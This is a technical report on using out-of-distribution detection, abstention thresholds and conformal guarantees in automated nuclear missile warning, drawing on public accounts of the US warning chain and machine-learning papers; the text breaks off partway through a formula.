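# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as safeguards in automated nuclear warning

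## How a missile warning chain works and what it means for it to abstain

A missile warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command centres that a government uses to detect missile launches and judge whether it is under attack. The system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by not reporting one that is (a missed attack). Either failure could be catastrophic if the system informs a leader who can fire nuclear weapons within minutes.

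Armed forces want to use machine learning to help sort the sensor data. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as missile launch or no launch. A plain classifier picks one of these classes even when an image is unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch such images automatically. The system then abstains, which means it passes the input on marked as undecided, without classifying it. Someone has to deal with the undecided case, and in missile warning they have very little time, as the public parts of the American chain show.

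### From launch to the president

The warning chain starts when satellites detect the heat from a large rocket engine's plume. The US Space Force runs these satellites, which sit in high orbits and form the Space-Based Infrared System. According to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the satellites immediately send their data to ground stations, which pass it to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States and Canada run jointly; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

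Several stages of computing turn the raw image into a report. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes these stages in a new constellation of several hundred satellites that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building in low orbit. A processor on each satellite picks possible targets out of the infrared images. It links these detections into two-dimensional tracks, which hold an object's position, brightness and motion across the field of view, and sends each track to the ground in a standard message format. Ground software relays the tracks to military and intelligence users and combines tracks from satellites that see the object from different angles into a three-dimensional track. All of this has to happen in near real time.

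STRATCOM's rules for missile warning became public through a freedom-of-information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes at length from the 2011 version, which newer rules may have replaced. In it STRATCOM divides warning into detection (picking a launch out of noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens US interests) and notification (telling the command centres). Detecting a missile is quite different from judging it a threat. Hayes notes that even an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically brings between six and 20 missiles. STRATCOM also concedes that it can adjust the balance between catching real events and issuing mistaken reports, but that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". For regional wars, where flight times are short,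 it accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, but for nuclear warning it demands reports that are "unambiguous".

Then people take over. According to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017), the early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether a missile is real or a false alarm. The team also states how confident it is in its verdict. If the confidence is high enough, officers open an emergency conference and, in Knight-Boyle's account, add people in order of seniority, up to the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. Air and Space Forces Magazine describes a Cold War version of this arrangement, in which NORAD's command director checked with sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a "Missile Display Conference". Foreign launches repeatedly triggered this routine.

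Radar detects a missile later, because the missile must first climb into view. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles. The table lists radar's contribution alongside the other timings, including flight times from an account of launch authority by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress.

| Event | Timing | Source |
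|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| Warning team judges it real or false | within 3 minutes | Ideastream Public Media |
| Radar picks up a land-based long-range missile | about 10 minutes after launch, depending on the launch point | Knight-Boyle |
| Missile from a submarine near the US coast arrives | about 15 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |
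| Missile from Russian territory arrives | about 30 minutes after launch | Congressional Research Service |
| Command centre transmits a presidential launch order | 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| US land-based missiles fire | as little as 2 minutes after the order reaches the crews | Knight-Boyle |

Assessment takes three minutes, transmission one and firing two, which leaves nine of the 15 minutes available against a submarine-launched missile. In those nine minutes, officials must hold the conference, find the president and give the briefing, the president must decide, and US missiles must get clear of their silos. The same calculation leaves 24 minutes against a land-based missile, but waiting for radar takes up a good part of them. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack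 Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures all assume that the president wants to launch before the warheads land. The president may also wait, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air could survive a first strike, and the Congressional Research Service describes an ongoing dispute over whether the option of a prompt launch is dangerous at all.

### Two kinds of sensor

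The main defence against a false alarm is a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may look like a missile's exhaust plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Likewise, infrared satellites should detect no plume when a flock of birds or a faulty receiver causes a false radar detection.

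Requiring two sensor types to agree reduces false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each type wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 periods of watch. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong together in one period out of a million. If a single cause can mislead both, the false-alarm rate may be far closer to one in 1,000 than one in a million. Requiring agreement also makes the system miss more attacks, because it fails to confirm an attack if either sensor misses it. If each type misses one attack in 1,000, the system will fail to confirm about two in 1,000.

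Two infrared satellites do not satisfy the rule, although a second viewpoint helps locate a missile. Both detect infrared radiation, so anything that looks like a missile plume in one satellite's data may well look like one in the other's.

A machine-learning system that merges all the sensor data can weaken the dual-phenomenology rule without anyone deciding to drop it. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, make this argument about China, which has built both infrared satellites and large radars. Chinese military researchers are working on models that fuse measurements from many sensors into a single assessment, and some of them expect such models to cut false alarms without slowing the response. Richter and Tom grant that fusion dampens the noise of any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But if command centre staff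 see only the fused assessment, they can no longer check that two separate sensors reached the same conclusion. Richter and Tom judge that China probably lacks a firm dual-phenomenology requirement, though they admit that outsiders cannot know this with high confidence. They outline a safer design in which each type of sensor has a separate algorithm that produces its own assessment.

### Where machine learning is entering

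American warning systems today are semi-automated. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), they detect and track missiles on their own, but human operators still interpret the data and assess the threat. Machine learning is beginning to appear in peripheral roles, for instance in Northrop Grumman's software for filtering out false missile tracks.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a much broader solicitation called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The office wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must deliver results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. It must produce "confidence-scored alerts" for workflows where an analyst decides,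 workflows that a person only supervises, and workflows that run automatically. It must also supply displays for operators and direct machine-to-machine feeds for automated command and control.

The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile defence project for a period when interceptors are scarce and operators must decide quickly where to use them. But some of the radars that warn of nuclear attack also serve missile defence, and the infrared satellites feed both regional and nuclear warning. Because the two missions share this hardware, a tool that worked well for one would probably be used for the other.

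The solicitation also doesn't require the system to abstain. A confidence score allows abstention only once someone sets a threshold and decides what happens to alerts below it. One of the listed requirements even discourages abstention. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded, which is when a cautious classifier would abstain most. Speed is not much of an obstacle to abstention. Five seconds is under 3% of the warning team's three minutes, which leaves nearly all of that time for a person to examine what the machine could not decide.

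It is less clear than official promises suggest whether a person must check the warning data. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". France has endorsed wording close to that of the United States, Britain promises human political control of its weapons, and in November 2024 the presidents of China and the United States jointly stressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article that collects these statements, objects that the loop clearly includes the order to launch, but nobody has spelled out whether it includes the assessment of early-warning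 data. A fully automated chain could turn satellite data into a high-confidence recommendation to the president and still formally leave a human in control, even though the president would have no other information to go on. The American commitment could be read more strictly because it includes "informing" the decision, while the joint statement with China covers only the decision itself. Pressure for stronger commitments comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states on 4 December 2026 to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

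### The terms, with one example

A hypothetical classifier receives a short series of infrared images of one hot spot and labels it "missile launch" or "no launch". Its training data contain high-orbit satellite recordings of many launches of known missile types, as well as of wildfires, gas flares, sun glint and aircraft using afterburners.

A familiar, or in-distribution, input is of the same kind as the training data, such as another launch of a known missile or another wildfire, in images from the same satellites. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a source or class that the training data did not cover. Unfamiliar inputs vary in how far they are from the training data. A new missile whose plume closely resembles those of known missiles is a near input, and a frame with a bright stripe from a broken detector is a far one. Near inputs are harder to flag because they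 look almost familiar.

They also differ in what has changed. The object itself may be new. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere after it leaves its booster, glows because air friction heats it, and a classifier trained only on rocket plumes has no example of that. Or a familiar missile may be viewed from a new position, such as low orbit. GAO lists separating a target from background clutter as harder from low orbit because the satellites move fast relative to the ground. A classifier trained on high-orbit images may or may not identify the missile correctly in the new view, but the correct answer is at least among its classes, whereas even a right answer about a new kind of object is partly luck.

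Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Missile warning will have plenty of it, because the Space Development Agency plans to order a new batch of satellites every two years and update the technology as it goes. The images would therefore keep changing even if no adversary built a new missile.

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. In selective classification, the model computes a confidence score for its own answer and abstains unless the score is high enough. The two methods can disagree. A faint plume on the horizon from a well-known missile is a familiar input with low confidence. The striped frame may look nothing like the training data and still be classified as "missile launch" with high confidence. Engineers can also run an ensemble of several models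 on the same input and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. If four of five models output "launch" and one outputs "no launch", the system might abstain.

None of these scores measures whether an attack is real. The training tape that caused a false warning in 1979 simulated an attack realistically, so its data would have scored as familiar.

Engineers grade the methods with a handful of numbers, and an invented test makes them concrete. Give the system 1,000 familiar inputs and 200 unfamiliar ones, and set the OOD detector's threshold so that it accepts 950 of the familiar inputs, or 95%. Suppose that 40 of the 200 unfamiliar inputs also get through. Then:

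- FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar at this setting, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Lower is better.
- Coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, is 95% on the familiar inputs alone.
- Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs it answers. If the classifier gets 19 of the 950 wrong, that is 2%.
- Needless abstentions are abstentions on familiar inputs that the model would have classified correctly. If it would have been right on 45 of the 50 it turned away, there are 45.

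A "false positive" in FPR@95 is an out-of-distribution input that the detector fails to flag. Readers who come from missile warning may mistake the term for a false alarm of attack. Depending on the class the model then picks, the unflagged input can lead to a false alarm, a missed attack or a correct answer by luck.

Across all 1,200 inputs, the system answers 990, so coverage is 82.5%. Those 990 include 40 unfamiliar inputs. If the system gets half of them wrong, its errors rise from 19 to 39 and its selective risk nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.9%. The true figure depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive in service, which no one can determine in advance.

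AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, a detector with a high score can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at the one threshold the operators use.

### Where the system could abstain

In the warning chain, "the system abstains" could mean that it declines to judge a single detection, one sensor's report or the combined assessment. The next stage receives something different in each case.

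Suppose the classifier runs at the first processor and abstains on a single hot spot. If the processor then drops the hot spot, the ground station receives nothing, so abstaining has the same effect as answering "no launch". If the hot spot was a missile, this could lead to a missed attack. The processor could instead forward the track with its position, motion and brightness and the label "undecided", though the standard message would need a field for that label. Ground software could then wait for more frames or compare a second satellite's view. Abstaining does the least harm at this stage because a few more seconds may resolve the doubt, but it could produce too many undecided tracks. A classifier that examined 10,000 hot spots a day and abstained on 5% of them would send 500 such tracks downstream, almost all of them harmless.

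When the infrared system abstains, officers at the warning centre learn that it has detected something but not classified it. The dual phenomenology rule covers two sources that both report an attack, and has no obvious place for one that reports "undecided". Suppose the radar confirms a missile ten minutes after launch. If officers insist on two positive reports, the infrared system's abstention works as a veto, and they may fail to report a real attack. If they let the radar's report stand alone, they lose the protection of a second sensor just when the first has detected something unfamiliar. Someone has to choose between these readings before the event, because three minutes is too short to debate them.

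STRATCOM's 2011 rules for regional warning give some indication of how a military organisation might choose. An operator who does not release a report on a missile that meets the release criteria has committed a "mission failure", and the definition Hayes quotes contains no exception for doubt. Under the same rules, the warning centre must relay a "worst case" picture to its users and identify whatever it knows to be false. An organisation with habits like these would tend to pass an undecided report upward as a possible attack. That may be sensible when troops need to take shelter from a short-range missile, but in nuclear warning it would mean that the machine's abstention contributed to an alarm.

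If the fused system abstains on the combined assessment, the emergency conference gets no machine verdict, and what it gets instead depends on the design. With separate assessments for each type of sensor, as Richter and Tom propose, the officers could see that the radar classifier had high confidence and the infrared classifier did not, and ask why. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand that outputs include the provenance of their data would also help. If the system delivered only a fused score, the officers could not tell whether the two sensors conflicted or had both detected something new. By this point the three minutes have passed, and senior officers, and perhaps a president with less than ten minutes to decide, must resolve the question without the infrared images in front of them.

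## Decision theory of declining to classify

Whether a system should abstain on an input depends on how likely an attack is and how harmful each possible mistake would be. Chow's rule, which the computer scientist C. K. Chow published in 1970, turns those quantities into two thresholds. Here the two classes are "attack" and "no attack", and choosing between them is harder than determining whether a missile has taken off.

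### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, given everything the sensors have recorded. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed attack and A the cost of abstaining. Correct answers cost nothing. The system has three options, with these expected costs:

- Report an attack: (1 − p) × F, because the report is wrong whenever there is no attack.
- Report no attack: p × M, because this report is wrong whenever there is one.
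- Abstain: A, whatever p is.

The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Abstaining is better than reporting an attack when A < (1 − p) × F, or p < 1 − A/F. It is better than reporting no attack when A < p × M, or p > A/M. The system should therefore report an attack if p exceeds 1 − A/F, report none if p is below A/M, and abstain in between. Chow assigned both errors the same loss, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version of that rule. Hu derives the general rule for unequal losses in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011).

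Suppose a false alarm and a missed attack each carry a loss of 1,000 (F = M = 1,000) and abstaining carries a loss of 1 (A = 1). The units are arbitrary because only the ratios affect the thresholds. The system should report an attack only if the probability of one, p, is above 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999, and report no attack only if p is below 1/1,000 = 0.001. At p = 0.5, either answer has an expected loss of 500, compared with 1 for abstaining. Even at p = 0.99, reporting an attack has an expected loss of 10, ten times that of abstaining. When errors are this much worse than a second look, the system should abstain unless it is almost certain.

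F and M need not be equal, and the dispute over prompt launch is partly about their ratio. Someone who trusts submarines to survive a first strike will probably think a missed warning less disastrous than a false one that starts a war. If F rises to 10,000 and M stays at 1,000, the upper threshold moves to 0.9999 and the lower one doesn't change, because each threshold depends on only one of the two values.

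### When the minutes run out

A = 1 is a generous assumption, because abstaining leads to a review, which takes time and may end in a mistake. If the reviewer gets a fixed share of cases wrong and each mistake carries a loss of 1,000, then A is 1,000 times the reviewer's error rate, plus a loss for the delay, which the table omits. The error rates are invented, and experiments with people are a better guide to how well anyone uses the time for review.

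| Reviewer's error rate | A | Report no attack below | Report an attack above | Width of the abstention band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 400 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

The band exists only while A is below FM/(F + M), which is 500 here. Hu includes this condition in the rule. The last row describes a reviewer who has no time to look at anything and tosses a coin, so passing a case to that reviewer is never better than letting the machine answer.

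No fixed abstention band can suit the whole warning chain. The band should be wide at the first processor, where waiting a few more seconds for images does almost no harm. Eight minutes into the flight of a missile from a nearby submarine, it should be narrow or gone. A designer who followed Chow's rule would move the band's two thresholds closer together as time ran out, and officers would have to remember that a late "attack" verdict rests on a weaker standard of proof than an early one.

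### The base rate

The thresholds apply to p, which depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if there is an attack than if there isn't.

Suppose that one event in a million is an attack. At Buckley's six to 20 missiles a shift, with three shifts a day, that would mean an attack roughly every 45 to 150 years, so the figure is not absurdly low. The prior odds of an attack are then 1 to 999,999. To raise them to 999 to 1, the odds at the upper threshold of 0.999, the evidence must be about a billion times likelier under attack than otherwise. Reaching the lower threshold of 0.001 takes a ratio of 1,001. The system should answer "no attack" if the ratio is below 1,001 and abstain if it is between 1,001 and about a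 billion.

Only very good sensors produce such ratios. If a sensor reports 99.9% of attacks and wrongly reports one harmless event in 1,000, its report has a likelihood ratio of 999, which raises the probability of attack to about 0.1%, just under the lower threshold. A second sensor of the same quality, with fully independent errors, raises it to about 50%, and a third raises it to just under the upper threshold of 0.999. Two excellent sensors that agree therefore justify abstaining in peacetime. In a crisis in which one event in 1,000 might be an attack, the same two reports raise the probability to the upper threshold, solely because the estimate of the political situation has changed.

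Confidence scores need the same correction. If half of a classifier's training examples are attacks, its score of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 999. At a base rate of one in a million, a displayed confidence of 99.9% would mean about a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way.

Chow's rule also needs an accurate p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to the 2020 paper on cost-sensitive classification, the system needs to know only whether p is above or below a threshold, which partly answers this objection. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps less when the threshold is 0.999, because telling 0.999 from 0.99 takes a long record of similar cases, and there is no record of nuclear attacks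 to check against.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a different failure. Hu separates "ambiguity" rejects, where an input lies between the classes, from "distance" rejects, where it lies far from all of them. Chow's rule handles ambiguity but not distance, because p depends only on how well the two classes fit an input relative to each other, and one can fit far better than the other even when both fit terribly. Suppose a striped frame from a broken detector has a probability density of 10⁻⁵⁰ under "attack" and 10⁻⁶⁰ under "no attack". The ratio is ten billion, which raises p from a prior of one in a million to above 0.999. A system following the rule would then report an attack, even though the image looks like nothing in either class. Only a separate check on how unusual the input is could prevent this.

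### What happens after an abstention

The system works as intended if the review settles the case in time. If time runs out first, the warning chain has to fall back on a default. Treating the case as no attack has an expected loss of p × M, and passing it up as a possible attack has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F if everyone above acts on it. The two direct answers have the same expected losses, so abstaining without a working review is equivalent to giving one of those answers.

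Defaulting to "no attack" turns every unresolved abstention on a real attack into a missed attack, but it never causes a false alarm. Passing undecided cases up the chain as attacks avoids those misses but turns every unresolved abstention on a harmless event into a false alarm. Suppose a system sees a million events, one of them an attack, and abstains on 5% of attacks and 5% of harmless events. This leaves about 50,000 harmless events undecided. If a missed attack and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1,000, treating undecided events as harmless carries a 5% chance of missing the attack through abstention, for an expected loss of 50. Treating them all as attacks raises about 50,000 false alarms, for a loss of about 50 million.

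That comparison makes the second default look worse than it is, because a report marked "possible attack" normally leads to a telephone conference long before any launch. Let C be the loss from one unfounded report. Passing a case up is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × C. With p at one in a million and M at 1,000, C must be below about 0.001, or a millionth of the loss from a missed attack. A single call to a duty officer might do that little harm, but after thousands of calls the officer would learn to ignore them.

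The case for passing events up is stronger if abstentions cluster on real attacks, as they might if an enemy used a new missile. Suppose the system abstained on half of all attacks and still on only 5% of harmless events. An abstention would then be ten times as likely under attack, which raises p only to one in 100,000. A crisis could raise p much more. With p at one in 1,000, passing an event up is worthwhile even if each unfounded report carries a loss of 1, the same as a review in the first example. On these numbers, "no attack" is the better default in quiet times, and passing events up becomes reasonable as tension rises. But leaders are also most likely to believe a false alarm when tension is high, so C rises along with p.

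### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

All of this requires numerical values for the costs F, M and A. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that such costs are often hard to set, as when an autopilot hands control back to a driver. The cost of a nuclear war is even harder to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead fix an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as it can without exceeding that rate.

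A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the inputs a classifier answers (selective risk) against the share of inputs it answers (coverage) as the confidence threshold is lowered. With a good confidence score, the most confident answers are nearly all right, so the curve starts near zero and climbs to the classifier's ordinary error rate at full coverage. With a useless score, the curve is flat, because abstaining discards right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The choice of score makes a large difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they used the network's highest class score, and more than 20% when they used how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

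They also give a procedure for choosing the threshold, called selection with guaranteed risk. An engineer supplies a trained classifier, a fresh set of labelled examples, a target risk, and a tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. The procedure then works as follows:

1. It sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to work out the highest true error rate that is still plausible given so few errors.
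3. If that bound is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more inputs. If not, it raises the threshold.
4. It repeats this, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 examples it needs 13 rounds, and it divides the tolerated failure probability among them so that repeated looks at the data do not spoil the guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the classifier alone had an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1% and a tolerated one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it, the selective version classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

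Even a strong guarantee on selective risk is inadequate for missile warning, because it averages errors over all accepted inputs and nearly all of those are harmless. If one event in a million is an attack, a classifier that always outputs "no attack" has full coverage and a selective risk of one in a million, but it misses every attack.

### Conformal risk control

A guarantee about missed attacks alone would be more useful, and conformal risk control can provide one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts from a loss that never increases as the engineer makes a setting more cautious. In missile warning, the engineer could do this by lowering the score at which the system reports a possible attack, and the loss could be 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a detected one. Given n labelled attacks, the method picks the least cautious setting at which (misses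 + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the target miss rate. The 1 added to the misses counts the next, unseen attack as missed, as a precaution. The probability of missing that attack is then no greater than the target.

For a target of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 labelled attacks with no misses among them. Recordings of that many real nuclear attacks don't exist, so the examples would have to be simulated, and the guarantee would hold for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

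The guarantee also holds only on average, and the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes that average over possible calibration sets as well as future inputs. Some calibration sets produce a setting that is too lax, and others one that is too strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a model that outlines growths in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A government that calibrates its system once gets only one split, so it would be better off with the kind of guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv offer, which limits the chance of drawing a bad one.

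The original method does not cover selective risk, because raising the threshold can increase it. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, its selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can miss its target by almost any amount with losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) fixes the problem with a correction that depends on how much the result changes when one calibration example is left out. For ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images, the correction was only 0.006.

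### Why the next input must resemble the last ones

All of these guarantees assume that calibration inputs and future inputs come from the same source. The conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled deck. The proof of conformal risk control uses this condition to treat the next input as equally likely to be any of the n + 1 inputs in a pool made up of the n calibration inputs and the next one. Its expected loss therefore equals the pool's average loss, which the method has already limited. If the next input comes from a different source, its expected loss can exceed that limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

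Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two partial remedies. If engineers know how much more common each kind of input is in service than in the calibration data, they can weight the calibration examples to match, but this does not help with a kind of input that has no examples. The second remedy limits the loss based on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. At a distance of 1, the limit allows any loss. The first remedy might help with a known missile that becomes more common, but neither helps with a weapon that nobody has recorded.

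Research in 2026 has gone further, though always by adding assumptions or accepting more abstention. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum abstention that a shift makes unavoidable. If a classifier's error rate on the new data is μ and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs, even with a perfect confidence score that makes every abstention remove an error. Kotte's experiments concern language models, but the arithmetic holds for any classifier. If a new batch of satellites pushed a classifier's error rate to 10% while the target stayed at 0.1%, it would have to abstain on at least 9.9% of inputs, or 991 of every 10,000 hot spots. The calculation also requires the error rate on the new data, which is unknown until someone labels a sample.

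A system that abstains on everything makes no errors, so an operator might reasonably require a minimum coverage as well as a low error rate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study these two requirements together under distribution shift. They assume that the right label for a given input stays the same, that no input is more than a fixed number of times more common in service than in the calibration data, and that no input falls outside the range of those data. They prove that even under these assumptions, if engineers know only the upper limit on the change in frequency, no valid procedure can reliably certify every workable case, however much data it gets. Their practical version also needs the inputs divided in advance into groups within which the frequencies all change by the same factor. In 1,024 simulated settings it issued only eight certificates, none of them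 false, while an idealised version given the exact frequencies issued 583.

Missile warning could violate each of these assumptions, and the first may be the weakest. A launch that looks exactly like last year's test could be an attack this year, so the same input would need a different label.

Labelling new data is another way to handle drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives a limit on selective risk that stays valid while the data drift, provided that someone labels a random sample of the current inputs. A warning centre could do this for routine launches, because it soon becomes clear that they were tests, but it couldn't do so for the opening minutes of an attack.

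In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) certify a separate threshold for each kind of labelled data and apply a stricter one to inputs that match none of them. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not encountered, and report measurements instead. With language models as classifiers and a 10% target, their method exceeded the target in three to five of 27 tests.

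### What a conformal OOD detector guarantees

An OOD detector is meant to remove unfamiliar inputs before the classifier answers. Conformal methods can limit how often the detector wrongly rejects familiar inputs, but they don't guarantee that it will catch unfamiliar ones.

The method counts how many of n familiar calibration inputs have a strangeness score at least as high as the new input's, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The result is a conformal p-value (unrelated to the p in Chow's rule). If three of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004. The detector flags the input when the p-value is at most a chosen level ε. If the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its rank among them is random, so the chance of a flag is at most ε. *iDECODe* (2022) states this limit for an image detector. *Testing for Outliers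 with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the limit so that it holds for the particular calibration set in use, not only on average across calibration sets.

Statisticians call such a mistaken flag a false alarm, but in a warning centre that phrase means a false report of an attack. ε limits the rate of flags on familiar inputs, and therefore the rate of needless abstentions. This limit no longer holds when the sensors change. After each new batch of satellites, a detector calibrated on the old ones could flag ordinary wildfires as unfamiliar.

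No comparable limit exists for unfamiliar inputs that get through. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a detector adds two scores, each of which varies around zero for familiar inputs, and flags large sums. If an unfamiliar source raises the first score by one and lowers the second by one, the distribution of the sum doesn't change, so a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs also flags 5% of these. Its FPR@95 is 95%, even though it meets its guarantee for familiar inputs. Testing the scores separately would catch more of these inputs, but it does worse than the sum when both scores rise together, so the better design depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive.

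The gap also appears in a more realistic setting. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) describes SCOPE, a conformal detector for accidents in nuclear power plants. SCOPE was trained on four families of simulated accidents and then had to flag others. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of known accidents, within its set limit of 5%. It caught nearly every run from four unknown families but only 8.8% of the runs from a fifth, in which the reactor changes so slowly that the sensor readings stay close to the familiar ones. The 5% limit was the same for all five families, so an operator could not have used it to predict which one SCOPE would miss.

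Tightening the limit to 1% made detection worse. With 142 calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/143, or about 0.7%. The added safety margin pushed SCOPE's threshold below that, so it could not flag any input. SCOPE met its guarantee because it flagged no known accidents, but it also missed every unknown one.

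## Learning theory on recognising unfamiliar inputs

A conformal guarantee holds for any strangeness score, however poor, so the score determines which unfamiliar inputs a detector catches. Most scores come from an already trained classifier. Theorists have studied when a score can work on inputs that nobody has recorded. Broadly, they have proved that it can if unfamiliar inputs are at least a minimum distance from familiar ones, or if the system first receives a large sample of the new inputs.

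### How detectors compute a score

A neural network classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. From these it computes one output for each class, f₁ to f_K, and picks the class with the largest output. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) sort 21 detectors by which of these values each one uses.

The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability, uses only the outputs. It converts them into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

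max over k of exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The score is the softmax probability of the most likely class, and a low score marks the input as unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier outputs 5 for "missile launch" and 1 for "no launch". Since exp(5) is 148.4 and exp(1) is 2.7, the score is 148.4/(148.4 + 2.7), or 98%. Those outputs give the same score whether the image shows a launch, a wildfire or a striped frame from a broken detector. Softmax divides the whole 100% among the known classes, with no share for "neither". Li and colleagues argue in *Position* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to identify inputs outside them.

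A common variant divides every output by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 10 the 98% becomes 60%. But with only two classes, this does not change the ranking of the images, so it cannot improve detection.

Softmax also ignores the overall size of the outputs. Outputs of 1 and −3 give 98% too, because the difference between them is still 4. The energy score keeps the size:

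T × log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

At T = 1, an image with outputs of 5 and 1 scores 5.02, and an image with outputs of 1 and −3 scores 1.02. If familiar images usually score above 4, a detector could flag the second image, but it could not flag a striped frame that happened to produce outputs of 5 and 1.

Other detectors use the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features, z, lie from the average features of the nearest class, μ_k:

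min over k of √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

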